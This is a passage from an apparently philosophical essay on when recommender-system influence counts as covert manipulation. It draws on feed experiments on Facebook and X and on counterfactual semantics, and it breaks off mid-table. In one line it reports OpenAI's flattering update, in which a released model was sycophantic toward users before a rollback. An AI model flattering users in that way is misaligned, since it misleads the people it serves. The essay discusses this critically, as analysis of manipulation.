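Facebook ran the best-known early experiments. Bond, Fariss and colleagues reported in 2012 on one that included about 61 million users during the 2010 American congressional elections. People who saw a voting reminder with pictures of friends who said they had voted were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no reminder, the same difference as in the subscription example.

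Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, studied 689,003 Facebook users. For a week, Facebook reduced the positive posts in some people's feeds and the negative posts in others'. People who saw fewer positive posts used more negative words in their own posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words. The paper concludes that emotions spread to people "without their awareness". The word counts are only indirect evidence for this, since they don't measure what anyone noticed or exactly how anyone felt. The journal, PNAS, later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* about consent and the chance to opt out.

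Researchers have since found ways to experiment without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension that rearranged people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model flagged posts expressing hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and similar attitudes. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. The study followed 1,256 American participants for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the changes began after the first three days.

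Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party, from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). *Science* published a later version of the paper in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which gives both effects as about two points. The researchers equate the effects with about three years of change in American partisan hostility.

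The changes had no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes, reposts or replies, so a platform that tracked only these usual measures would not have detected their influence. They affected anger and sadness by about four or five points out of 100 in answers to questions that the extension showed inside the feed, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions. The effects on warmth are only just statistically significant, so their true size is quite uncertain.

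When asked afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience on X, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no impact, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. The 74.2% figure covers the control groups too, whose feeds the researchers had not rearranged and who were mostly right to notice nothing, so it doesn't measure the share of people who missed the influence.

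Even if participants had noticed the rearranged posts, they would not have known from this how their feelings had changed. If the treatment and control groups were about equal in size, the interval around the 2.11-point difference implies that people's ratings varied by roughly 13 points for other reasons. Someone whose rating rose from 28 to 31 could not tell whether the feed, the news or a pleasant conversation with a neighbour caused the change.

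### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues chose which posts to move, so their experiment tested exposure to hostile posts, not a learned policy. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's own recommender in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or to its chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The experiment lasted about seven weeks. Before it began, 76% of the users had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

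| Outcome | Switching on: stayed chronological → switched to algorithmic | Switching off: stayed algorithmic → switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% → 82.1% | 80.5% → 78.9% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% → 25.2% | 23.4% → 22.4% |
| Did not have a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% → 40.9% | 41.0% → 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% → 11.7% | 9.8% → 10.0% |

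All the differences from switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of those from switching it off are. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on hostility between the parties.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and would still see posts from those accounts if they switched back. People already using the algorithm may have started following such accounts long before the study, which would explain why switching it off changed little. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed in ways the researchers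 could not measure.

The result about Trump shows how little such an experiment reveals about one person. For someone who switched to the algorithmic feed and considers the investigations unacceptable, Tian and Pearl's formula gives a probability between about 22% and 100% that she would not have held this view if she had stayed on the chronological feed. Because the interval around the average effect runs from 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points, the lower bound itself could be anywhere from about 3% to 40%.

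The results by party suggest that the effects were mostly on Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The researchers say the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. If the pattern is real, the average understates the effect on some users and overstates it on others.

### What null results leave open

In an earlier study described by Gauthier and colleagues, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 election. This changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Studies of reshared posts and like-minded sources on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes. Experiments in which people stopped using Facebook had mixed results. One in 2018 reduced polarisation. Another in 2020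 appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The simplest explanation of the Meta results is that the feeds had little or no political effect. The results also fit Gauthier and colleagues' suggestion that the algorithm had already influenced users before the study began. Or the feeds may have pushed people in opposite directions, so that the effects cancelled out. That would require something of a coincidence, so it shouldn't be the default explanation, but comparing averages can't rule it out.

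Researchers can look for cancellation by comparing the spread of answers. If a feed makes some people much warmer towards the other party and others much colder, ratings in that group will usually vary more. This doesn't work for a yes-or-no outcome such as subscribing, where the average already determines the spread. It can also fail for ratings, as in the model of Lanzetti and colleagues, where everyone's opinion changes but the spread stays the same.

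A small effect can also produce a null result. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm off, the share who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable fell by 1 percentage point. The reported significance level implies an interval from a fall of about 3.6 points to a rise of about 1.6. A difference of 0.4 points, like the one in the subscription example, is well within that interval.

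These experiments also can't show what would happen if a platform changed everybody's feed at once, because they changed the feeds of individuals and left everyone else's alone. If a new recommender made a million people angrier, those people would also write angrier posts for one another to read.

### What one user could know

If the company publishes its experiment, a viewer can know as well as its analysts do that the new feed raises subscriptions from 10.0% to 10.4%. This fact about the group is informative about people like her, and she might reasonably want to know it before choosing a feed. But she can't tell from it whether she was one of the people whose choice the feed changed.

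She could also know a probability about herself. One such probability is a 0.4-point rise in her own chance of subscribing, but the experiment doesn't show that hers rose, because it may have fallen while other people's rose by more than 0.4 points. Another is the probability that she subscribed because of the feed, which lies between 3.8% and 100%. Even if she understands that range perfectly, she may have learned almost nothing about what happened to her.

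A patient person could measure some effects that are too small to notice. Suppose a viewer watches for an average of an hour a night, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and tosses a coin each evening to decide which of two feeds to use. If the new feed adds ten minutes a night, she would need about 63 nights with each feed to detect the effect, by the same standards as before. If it adds one minute, she would need about 6,300 nights with each, or more than 34 years in total. She could measure the one-minute effect in principle, but the experiment would take too long to be worthwhile.

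Her coin-tossing would work only if the feed she used one night had no effect on the next. Gauthier's results suggest that social media feeds often do have lasting effects, because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm introduced to them. A serial she discovers on a night with the new feed will still tempt her when she is back on the old one. Even a perfect experiment on herself would measure only the new feed's average effect on her across many nights, not its effect on any particular night.

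Evidence about one person can't show whether some other effects occurred, even large ones. A person subscribes for the first time, votes in a particular election or quits a particular job only once, so she can't repeat the choice with and without the feed. She can only ask herself what she would have done otherwise, and Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study shows how unreliable such answers can be. If the new feed did win over 104 people in a thousand and drive away 100, it changed what all 204 of them did, but their records for that month could look just like those of people it barely affected.

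A one-off act sometimes leaves evidence of what caused it. If a viewer first learned of a petition from her feed and signed it a minute later, the feed very probably made the difference. She is much less likely to find such evidence if the feed influenced her through dozens of ordinary posts over several weeks, each of which she might have seen anyway.

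## Whether the awareness test has an answer when nobody knows the mechanism

The counterfactual-disapproval test depends on how a person would react to a full explanation of an influence. For the video app, perhaps nobody has such an explanation to give. One could argue from this that the test has no answer:

1. An influence is covert if the person would disapprove of it on becoming fully aware of it.
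2. Full awareness includes the mechanism.
3. No description of the mechanism exists that a human could grasp.
4. A conditional whose "if" clause has no definite content is neither true nor false.

It would follow that whether the app's influence is covert is undefined. "Mechanism" here means both the rule the policy follows and the way its choices affect the viewer.

This argument is a reconstruction. Carroll and colleagues' assent rule is close to the first premise, and their warning that nobody may be able to translate a system's concepts into human ones is close to the third. The second premise takes a side on what has to stay hidden, a question raised in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*.

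### Four ways the test could fail

People who say that awareness makes no sense for opaque systems could mean any of four things, which call for different responses.

| Outcome | What has gone wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Every opaque influence counts as covert, so the condition sorts nothing | A different condition |
| Unknown | There is a right answer, but nobody can find it | Research, if the answer can be found at all |
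| Indeterminate | Several answers are equally correct | A decision about which explanation counts |
| Vacuous | The "if" clause describes something impossible | A different "if" clause |

Triviality is mainly a problem for the actual-unawareness test. Carroll and colleagues say that the behaviour of many AI systems "may already satisfy covertness", because people understand so little about how the systems work and affect them. They also mention programs that learn the best order in which to give students maths exercises. If nobody can say why a certain order works, such a program's influence is about as covert as the video app's. A definition of manipulation could still separate the two by whether they cause harm, but covertness would not help distinguish them. Since covertness comes in degrees, a student who knows the program's objective may count as somewhat less unaware. But that difference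 depends on her knowledge of the objective, so the mechanism is irrelevant to it.

A question can have an answer even if nobody can find it out. Suppose a letter to the viewer burns before anyone opens it. Nobody will ever know whether it would have made her angry, but there is probably a fact about how she would have reacted, because the letter had specific words in it and she has a particular temper.

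The argument's conclusion, that covertness is undefined, is closest to the third outcome. In *The Possibility of Partial Definition*, Soames (2023) holds that the rules for a vague word cover only some cases. In the rest, they support neither the claim that the word applies nor the claim that it doesn't. "Covert" may be such a word. It plainly applies to subliminal pictures and not to a sales pitch that the listener sees through, but perhaps nobody has ever needed a rule for influence that no one can explain. If so, people could add a rule, but they would be deciding how to use the word rather than discovering something about the app.

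Variation between people doesn't make the test indeterminate. It can have a definite answer for each viewer, even if the answers differ.

### How a sentence about what would have happened can be true

The fourth premise concerns counterfactuals, which are "if" sentences about hypothetical situations, such as "If she knew how the app worked, she would disapprove." Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the account most popular among philosophers in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Roughly, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in all the worlds that make the "if" clause true and otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a glass that nobody dropped. When we judge what would have happened if someone had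 dropped it, we ignore worlds in which bubble wrap suddenly appears around it.

The conversation partly determines which worlds count as close. In an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, one person says that if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, and another says he would have used catapults. The first sounds right in a discussion of Caesar's brutality and the second in a discussion of his weapons. The awareness test also leaves some details of the situation open. A viewer might react differently to an explanation at breakfast than in the middle of an episode at two in the morning, but researchers can settle this detail by specifying when she hears it.

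Specifying how she comes to understand the app is harder. The encyclopedia describes a thrill-seeker, originally Frank Jackson's example, who sits on the edge of a roof with no net below. If he jumped, he would die. But he isn't suicidal, so one could also say that if he jumped, he would have put up a net first. To reach the second conclusion, one reasons backwards from the jump to what would have led to it.

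The awareness test seems meant to keep the viewer as she is and add only the knowledge. Someone who reasons that she could understand the recommender's weights only if she were a machine-learning researcher with an astonishing memory, who might admire the app, has changed the viewer as well. Adding only the knowledge is easy to imagine with a short explanation but not with a billion weights, because a mind that could take them in would differ from hers in many ways, perhaps including what it objected to.

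Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about cases where different possible worlds are equally close to the actual one. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, both might have been Italian or both might have been French, and neither possibility seems closer to the actual world. Lewis concluded that "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Verdi would have been French" are both false. Stalnaker held that for any possible "if" clause, a given result either would follow or would not, though it may be indeterminate which. He explained this indeterminacy with supervaluation.

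Supervaluation is a method for dealing with vague words, which can be made precise in several acceptable ways. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Roberts (2013), in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, gives the example of Mark, who is borderline bald. On the usual version of the method, "Mark is bald" is neither true nor false. Stalnaker applied this method to the closeness of possible worlds. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, then on some ways of making "closest" precise Bizet would have been Italian, and on others Verdi would have been French.

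Both sides have evidence from ordinary speech. According to *Talking about worlds*, even Lewis conceded that it sounds contradictory to deny both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* adds the case of a fair coin that nobody flips. Most people think there is a 50% chance that it would have landed heads if someone had flipped it, which is hard to explain if "it would have landed heads" is false. In Lewis's favour, neither sentence about Bizet and Verdi seems true.

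The dispute affects whether the video app's influence counts as covert. Suppose a viewer disapproves of the influence in some of the closest worlds where she is fully aware, and accepts it in others. On Lewis's account, "she would disapprove" is false, so by the first premise the influence is not covert. But "she would accept it" is also false, so the same influence would be covert if the test instead counted influence as covert unless she would accept it. On Stalnaker's account, neither version of the test gives a settled verdict.

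So the fourth premise fits Stalnaker's account of ties better than Lewis's. Lewis's account avoids the conclusion that covertness is undefined, but its answer depends on a wording choice that whoever wrote the test may not have considered.

### Three true descriptions of one policy

Suppose researchers study the video app and arrive at three descriptions of how it chooses videos late at night:

- It ranks videos by how many minutes it predicts the viewer will watch.
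- It repeats what similar users kept watching at night.
- It favours videos that leave people agitated.

All three descriptions could be true. The app may predict long viewing for a video because similar users kept watching it, and they may have kept watching because it agitated them. The first is about the number the recommender computes, the second is about the pattern in the log that this number reflects, and the third is about what the chosen videos do to people. The recommender may contain nothing that represents agitation.

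Suppose these descriptions are equally good, and learning any one of them makes a person fully aware of the policy. Three viewers might react as follows.

| Viewer | Predicted minutes | Similar users | Agitation | Verdict on the influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film student who enjoys being kept on edge | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Not covert |
| A father who wants to unwind | Accepts | Accepts | Disapproves | None |
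| A retired teacher who wants no program choosing for her | Disapproves | Disapproves | Disapproves | Covert |

Supervaluation gives a definite verdict only if every admissible description leads to the same one. The influence on a viewer is definitely covert if she would disapprove under every admissible description, and definitely not covert if she would disapprove under none. The father's case gets neither verdict, because he would disapprove under some descriptions but not others. The researchers know all three descriptions and how he would react to each, so the lack of a verdict is not due to ignorance.

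Adding descriptions to D can remove a definite verdict but can't create one. Suppose a viewer has a 20% chance of disapproving of any given description, independently of the others. With three descriptions, the chance that she accepts them all is 0.8³ = 51.2%, and the chance that she rejects them all is 0.2³ = 0.8%, which leaves a 48% chance of no verdict. With ten descriptions, the chance of no verdict is about 89%. Real reactions aren't independent, since someone who dislikes one description will often dislike the next, so the real chance of no verdict is lower. But the calculation shows why it matters which descriptions are admissible. For example, "It is a computer program" is true of the app but explains too little to count.

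A good reply to this example is that full awareness means knowing all three descriptions. The father would then know that the app tends to agitate him, and he would disapprove. This seems right, so several true descriptions don't make the test indeterminate if a person can take them all in.

The problem returns when there are more facts than anyone can hold in mind, because someone then has to choose which ones to include, and that choice may determine the answer. Wording may matter too. "Agitated" and "gripped" could describe the same racing pulse, but a viewer might object to one and not the other.

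Experiments by Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show that rewording an "if" clause can change people's judgements even when the two versions are logically equivalent. In the scenario, a light is on whenever two switches are in the same position, and both are currently up. People readily accepted "If either switch A or switch B were down, the light would be off." They were much less willing to accept "If switch A and switch B weren't both up, the light would be off." The second wording seems to bring to mind the case where both switches are down and the light is on. These judgements were about electric lights, so they are only suggestive of how people would react to being influenced.

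Wording also affects people's reactions in cases that don't involve learned influence. A patient may agree to an operation with a 95% survival rate and balk at one with a 5% death rate, yet few people would conclude that consent to surgery is undefined. Doctors give both figures and avoid loaded words. Researchers explaining the app could do much the same, and the test would then lack an answer only for viewers whose reactions still changed with the wording.

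We may still be able to say something useful about those viewers. The encyclopedia gives an example from Malte Willer of an urn with 90 gold coins, 10 silver coins and one plastic coin, where only gold wins. On one reading, the sentence "If John were to draw a gold or silver coin, he would win" is false, because it requires that he would win with either kind. On another, it is 90% likely to be true, because 90 of the 100 gold and silver coins are gold.

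By analogy, one could ask how likely the father would be to disapprove if someone explained the app to him. The 90% comes from the urn, but nothing about the app determines how much weight each explanation should have. Researchers could set the weights by giving people one of the three explanations at random. If a third of fathers like him received each explanation, and only the one about agitation made them disapprove, a third would disapprove. But that figure would depend on the weights the researchers chose.

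### Not yet described, or impossible to describe

In one sense the third premise is false of every recommender. The weights and the code that runs them completely describe the learned policy, because they determine which video follows any viewing history. But no one can hold them in mind. Reading a billion weights at one per second, without sleeping, would take nearly 32 years, and the reader would learn very little that she would recognise as an explanation. The weights also leave out the viewer's psychology, so they can't describe the whole mechanism of influence.

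This is why the premise is that no description exists "that a human could grasp". That could mean that nobody has found one yet, or that none exists. Interpretability research has partly succeeded, so it is safer to claim only that nobody has found one yet for most current systems.

The conditional can have a truth value even if nobody has described the mechanism yet. In the 1840s, doctors went from dissecting corpses to delivering babies without disinfecting their hands, and many of the mothers died of infections. Nobody at the time understood how bacteria caused these deaths. Yet it was surely true that many of those doctors would have been horrified if they had understood. The "if" clause had definite content because a mechanism existed, whether or not anyone could describe it. In the same way, it may be true now that a viewer would disapprove of what the app is doing to her, even if researchers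 take another twenty years to find out what that is.

This is a strong objection to the step from the third premise to the fourth. To conclude that covertness is undefined, the argument needs the stronger claim that no understandable description exists. Carroll and colleagues' warning about translating a system's concepts leaves this possibility open, but nobody has shown that it is true of any deployed recommender.

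Whether a description is possible is also partly a matter of degree. Suppose the best one-page description of the policy correctly predicts 70% of the app's recommendations, the best ten-page description predicts 80%, and the best thousand-page description predicts 95%. A viewer could read the one page, then the ten pages, and perhaps a good summary of the thousand. If she disapproves at every stage, that is decent evidence that she would still disapprove if she understood the whole policy, even if no human could. The last 5% might still contain something that would change her mind. But if her view keeps reversing as the descriptions improve, there is less reason to think there is a fact about what she would say if fully aware.

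The argument may also prove too much. Some salespeople are good at getting customers to buy things they don't want, but can't say how they do it, and psychologists may not be able to either. If covertness were undefined for the app because there is no description of its mechanism that people can grasp, it would be undefined for these salespeople too. Yet people don't usually hesitate over such cases. Knowing what the salesperson is after and what tends to happen to his customers seems to be enough. This suggests that the second premise is too strong, since awareness of aims and effects may be what matters.

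### When the "if" clause is impossible

Someone might defend the argument by claiming that full awareness is impossible, so it makes no sense to ask how a person would react to it. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* surveys philosophers' views on counterfactuals with impossible "if" clauses. On the standard accounts, they are all true because no possible world makes the "if" clause true, so there is no closest such world in which the second half could fail. Lewis imagined people responding to such a clause with a shrug and saying that, if that were so, "anything you like would be true".

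The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle using only a straightedge and compass, which mathematicians later proved impossible. The standard accounts therefore imply, oddly, that if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger.

Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, defends the view that all such sentences are true, or at least not false, and argues that some seem false only because we rely on a fallible rule of thumb. According to Kocurek, the rule is that if two results can't both happen, we assume that "this would happen" and "that would happen" can't both be true. Hobbes obviously would not have ended world hunger, so we conclude that "he would have" is false. Williamson thinks the rule usually works but fails when the "if" clause is impossible. His opponents say that some of these sentences are false, and many of them add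 impossible worlds to the theory to allow for this.

This dispute probably doesn't affect a viewer who can't hold a billion weights in mind. Her limits come from biology, and there is a possible world in which people have far better memories. Kocurek sets aside clauses that are only physically impossible, such as "if something had travelled faster than light", because they don't raise the same puzzle. The sentence isn't automatically true, though the closest world in which she grasps the weights may be very strange, and it may be hard to say how she would react there.

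If the test requires a short explanation, its "if" clause may be impossible in a stricter sense. Consider the sentence "If she grasped a one-page description that predicts 99% of the app's choices, she would disapprove." Once the weights, viewing histories and language are fixed, whether such a page exists looks like a mathematical question. If it doesn't exist, her grasping it is impossible in much the same way as squaring the circle. A page might describe a simpler app, but the test would then be about a different app.

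On the standard accounts, it would then be true both that she would disapprove and that she would not. By the first premise, the influence would count as covert, as would every other influence whose rule doesn't fit on a page, including that of the helpful maths program, so the vacuous outcome would become the trivial one. On a less common view that Kocurek mentions, all such sentences are false, so none of these influences would be covert. Using impossible worlds would allow different verdicts for different apps, but someone would have to say which impossible page is closest to reality and what is written on it. Dropping the demand for a single page would be much simpler.

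### When the missing item is the individual effect

Population-level influence needs separate treatment because a viewer may know the rule without knowing how it affected her. Suppose the video app's new feed puts serials at the top of the screen, under a rule that anyone can read, and psychologists understand exactly why serials hold people. The third premise is then false, but a viewer who subscribed while using this feed still can't know whether she would have subscribed with the old one.

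Either the new feed made the difference or it didn't. Unlike the three descriptions of the policy, these two possibilities can't both be true, and both are easy to understand. If there is a fact about what she would have done with the old feed, even though nobody knows it, the "if" clause has definite content and the argument fails at the fourth premise.

Suppose she would resent a feed that had caused her to subscribe, but would not mind one that had no effect on her decision. With the subscription rates from the earlier example, 10.0% and 10.4%, the probability that she would be resentful on learning the truth is somewhere between 3.8% and 100%. The range is this wide because she doesn't know whether the feed influenced her decision. If it didn't, there was no influence to be covert. If it did, she already knows, without any data, that she would disapprove of how it did so, which makes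 the influence covert by the counterfactual-disapproval test.

The actual-unawareness test does worse here. If being aware of an influence required knowing its effect on oneself, nearly all influence would be covert, because people seldom know for certain what they would have done without a leaflet, a price cut or a friend's advice. The test would then be trivially met by even the plainest persuasion, as well as by opaque machines.

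Some individual effects are indeterminate until someone specifies the comparison. In a footnote about what the absence of a recommender could mean, Carroll and colleagues list random recommendations, a newest-first list, a competitor's recommender, and no platform. Suppose a viewer went to bed at 12:10 a.m. She would have gone to bed at 11:00 p.m. with no video app, at 11:40 p.m. with a newest-first list, and at midnight with a competitor's recommender. The recommender delayed her bedtime by 70, 30 or 10 minutes, depending on the comparison, and she might resent the first delay but not mind the last. Specifying the comparison solves the problem, as in the subscription example, which compares the new feed with the old one.

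Chance raises a harder problem, because the calculations about necessity assume that each viewer either definitely would or definitely would not have subscribed with the old feed. Alan Hájek, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false because physics leaves a small chance that things would have gone otherwise. On his view, even "If I were in my office, I would breathe normally" is false, since there is a tiny chance that all the air molecules would end up outside. Others reply that such sentences are often true because people ignore far-fetched possibilities in conversation, or that they are unsettled rather than false. But a decision to subscribe could depend on chance much more than the behaviour of the air in an office does, and then the alternative would not be far-fetched.

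Suppose chance works as if each viewer drew a number from 1 to 1,000. A viewer subscribes with the old feed if she draws 100 or lower, and with the new feed if she draws 104 or lower. One viewer has the new feed and subscribes. If we keep her number fixed and switch her to the old feed, she would not have subscribed only if she drew 101, 102, 103 or 104, which has a probability of 4/104, or 3.8%. If we instead imagine a fresh draw with the old feed, the probability that she would not have subscribed is 900/1,000, or 90%.

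Both ways of imagining the alternative have some support. The encyclopedia describes a case, named after Sidney Morgenbesser, in which someone declines to bet on heads and the coin lands heads. It is natural to say he would have won if he had bet. This keeps the result of the toss fixed, presumably because his bet would not have affected the coin. But a different feed would have changed the viewer's evening, and it isn't clear whether we should assume that chance events would still have turned out the same way. Someone who knew every probability exactly could still be unable to say whether the viewer would have subscribed anyway. In that case, the feed's effect on her would really be indeterminate.

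The chances could still be definite. The encyclopedia discusses counterfactuals about chance, and one about a viewer would be "If she had kept the old feed, her chance of subscribing would have been 10.0%." The viewer can understand the claim that the new feed raised her chance from 10.0% to 10.4% and decide whether she would mind, even though the company's experiment can't confirm it in her case.

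## Testing awareness of aims and effects instead of mechanisms

Examples from medicine suggest that people can be fully aware of an influence without knowing its mechanism. If so, the argument that covertness is undefined for opaque systems rests on a false assumption. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for decades, though researchers are still unsure why it helps. Few people would say these drugs worked on patients covertly. The patients knew what the drug was for, what it usually did and what could go wrong, and they could agree to take it on that basis.

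Medicine also gives a reason to trust measured effects more than explanations. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove as much tissue as possible, because their theory of the disease implied that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. A patient who understood the surgeon's whole theory could have known less about what the operation would do for her than someone who had read only the results of a good trial. Likewise, an explanation based on unfinished serials could be wrong even if the video app's company had correctly measured how much sleep its viewers lose.

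### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The comparison works only if somebody has measured the right outcome. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were developing lung cancer and dying at higher rates than the control group. If the researchers had measured only the vitamins in people's blood, the pills would have looked like a success. Watch time is similar to the vitamin level, because the company set out to raise it and it is poor evidence of whether viewers are better off.

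A drug also stays the same, so old trials still apply to it. The video app's company may retrain its recommender every night, so an experiment from March may not describe the system's effect on people in September. To keep its results current, the company would have to repeat the experiment often or keep some users off the recommender permanently.

Patients usually take a drug for the effect that its trial measured, whereas people don't install a video app to sleep less. Patients can also usually refuse a drug. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that informed consent may be particularly hard to obtain for AI systems, because ordinary users may not understand them and may have no equally capable alternative.

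Ignorance of the mechanism causes none of these problems. A company could fix most of them by running better experiments and publishing the results. Until it does, its users know less about the app than patients knew about aspirin, even if they have read on a help page that the app tries to keep them watching.

### Knowing the objective and the measured effects

The simplest fix is to change what counts as full awareness, so that a person is fully aware of an influence once she knows the system's objective and its measured effects on people like her. Either of the original tests can use this standard. The influence is covert if she lacks this knowledge or, under the counterfactual test, if she would disapprove of the influence once she had it.

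The revised test works well for the nurse who falls asleep to serials. If the company knows how much sleep viewers like her lose and hasn't told her, she is unaware of something important, and one sentence on her screen would be enough to inform her. The test also doesn't count every opaque system as covert. A student who knows that the maths program is meant to raise her marks, and by how much it does so on average, is fully aware even if nobody can explain the program's choices.

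The repaired test goes wrong when a person accepts the effect but would object to the means. Imagine a widower who knows, and is happy, that the app maximises watch time and that people like him watch an extra 20 minutes a night. Unknown to everyone, the app has learned that he stays longer when the presenter resembles his late wife. He would probably be horrified to find out, but by this test he is already fully aware. The problem might remain even if the company measured whether the app prolongs people's grief and told them if it does. He might object even if his grief were unchanged, because he doesn't want a machine to use his wife's face in this way.

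The test also favors companies that don't study their effects on viewers. If a company has measured only its effect on watch time, a viewer who knows about that effect knows every measured effect. A rival that studied its viewers' sleep and didn't disclose the result would do worse on the test, even if its viewers slept as well as the first company's.

### Counting what the builder should have found out

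A company can't use ignorance as an excuse so easily if full awareness includes whatever it could have found out with reasonable effort, because its ignorance may then be a fault. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator needn't be aware of any intention to manipulate. It is enough to have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. This fits a company that trains a system to raise watch time by any means that works and never checks how the system does it.

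This test handles OpenAI's flattering update well. The company already knew that sycophancy was a risk, so it could probably have written its sycophancy test before the release instead of after the rollback. Users were therefore unaware of something OpenAI could have told them, even though nobody there had recognised it on the day of the release.

Someone has to decide how much effort is reasonable. One approach, familiar from the law of negligence, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a sleep study would cost €100,000, and the engineers think there is a 2% chance that a new feed does €10 worth of harm to each user in a year. With a million users, the expected harm is

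0.02 × 1,000,000 × €10 = €200,000

so the company should run the study if it would remove the harm it found. With 10,000 users, the expected harm is only €2,000, and the study isn't worth its cost. This approach suits population-level influence, because an effect too small for anyone to notice can justify an expensive study if it reaches millions of people. But it has an odd consequence. The same feed could cost two equally ignorant viewers the same amount of sleep, and the influence would be covert only for the one who used the larger platform.

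A more serious problem arises when the company runs every study that a sensible expert would ask for, but the recommender has learned a tactic that nobody has thought of and no study detects. Viewers know as little as if the company had been careless, yet the influence doesn't count as covert. The test has become a way to judge whether the company is to blame, which matters but is a separate question from what viewers know. Hindsight can also distort judgements of blame, because the study that would have detected a tactic seems obvious once the tactic is known.

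### Letting a group judge the average

Neither repair helps much with a feed that raises subscriptions from 10.0% to 10.4%, because a viewer who knows those figures still can't tell whether the feed changed her own decision. But users as a group could decide whether they want a feed that has this effect on a population, just as residents can vote on a speed limit without knowing whose life it will save. By the collective-approval test, an influence is covert if the people subject to it would disapprove as a group on learning its objective and average effect.

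Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give a reason for judging such effects collectively. It can be hard to manipulate one person's opinion, but a widely used recommender could let a minority steer a whole population through many small effects. They mention citizens' assemblies as a form of democratic oversight, and formal voting methods as a way to choose a system's objective. An assembly of a hundred users could learn that seeing more hostile posts makes people about two points colder towards the other party, question the researchers about the evidence, and vote, even if no member had noticed the effect.

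It is less clear what to do when users disagree. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching on X's algorithm led more people to follow conservative accounts and to object to the criminal investigations into Trump. Some conservatives might welcome that influence, but many liberals would resent it. Under majority rule, the verdict would depend on which group was larger on X, and it could reverse if enough liberals left. People who don't use X also have a stake, since they live with the election results.

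Requiring unanimity would protect minorities but block almost everything. If each user independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting, an assembly of 100 would approve unanimously about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰), but a million users would almost never do so.

Approval of an average effect may also fail to cover the people affected most. Suppose a feed reduces viewers' sleep by an average of four minutes a night, but 900 of every 1,000 viewers lose none and 100 night-shift workers lose 40 minutes each. All of them might approve of a feed that reduces sleep by "four minutes on average". If the night-shift workers learned how the loss was distributed, they would probably object, but the other 900 could outvote them. The collective test gets this case wrong because the other viewers' approval can't make a night-shift worker aware of her lost sleep or give consent on her behalf.

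The company could report the effect on each recognisable group and require each group's approval. This would protect the night-shift workers if someone thought to compare them with everyone else, but it wouldn't work if the people affected most shared no characteristic that the company records. The subscription figures have the same weakness, because a group that approved the rise of 0.4 points wouldn't know whether the feed had persuaded a few people to subscribe, or had persuaded many and put off almost as many.

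If people could switch the feed off, the vote would matter less, because dissenters could opt out. But on a social network, they would still read posts by people who had kept it on and become angrier.

### Whether disclosure weakens an influence

These repairs assume that people can use information about aims and effects when nobody can explain the mechanism to them. Experiments on default options are a reasonable test of this assumption, because researchers have several competing explanations of why defaults work. A default is the option that takes effect unless a person chooses another. People may keep it out of inertia, take it as a recommendation, or assume that most people choose it.

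In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in a practice version of a form used to tell doctors what treatment a person wants near death. The form had default answers already ticked, which were randomly assigned to favour either comfort or living as long as possible. Some participants learned about the defaults before filling in the form, and others only afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked. The participants were unusually well educated and about 50 years old on average. The paper gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.

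The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

| When people learned about the default | Comfort already ticked | Longer life already ticked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
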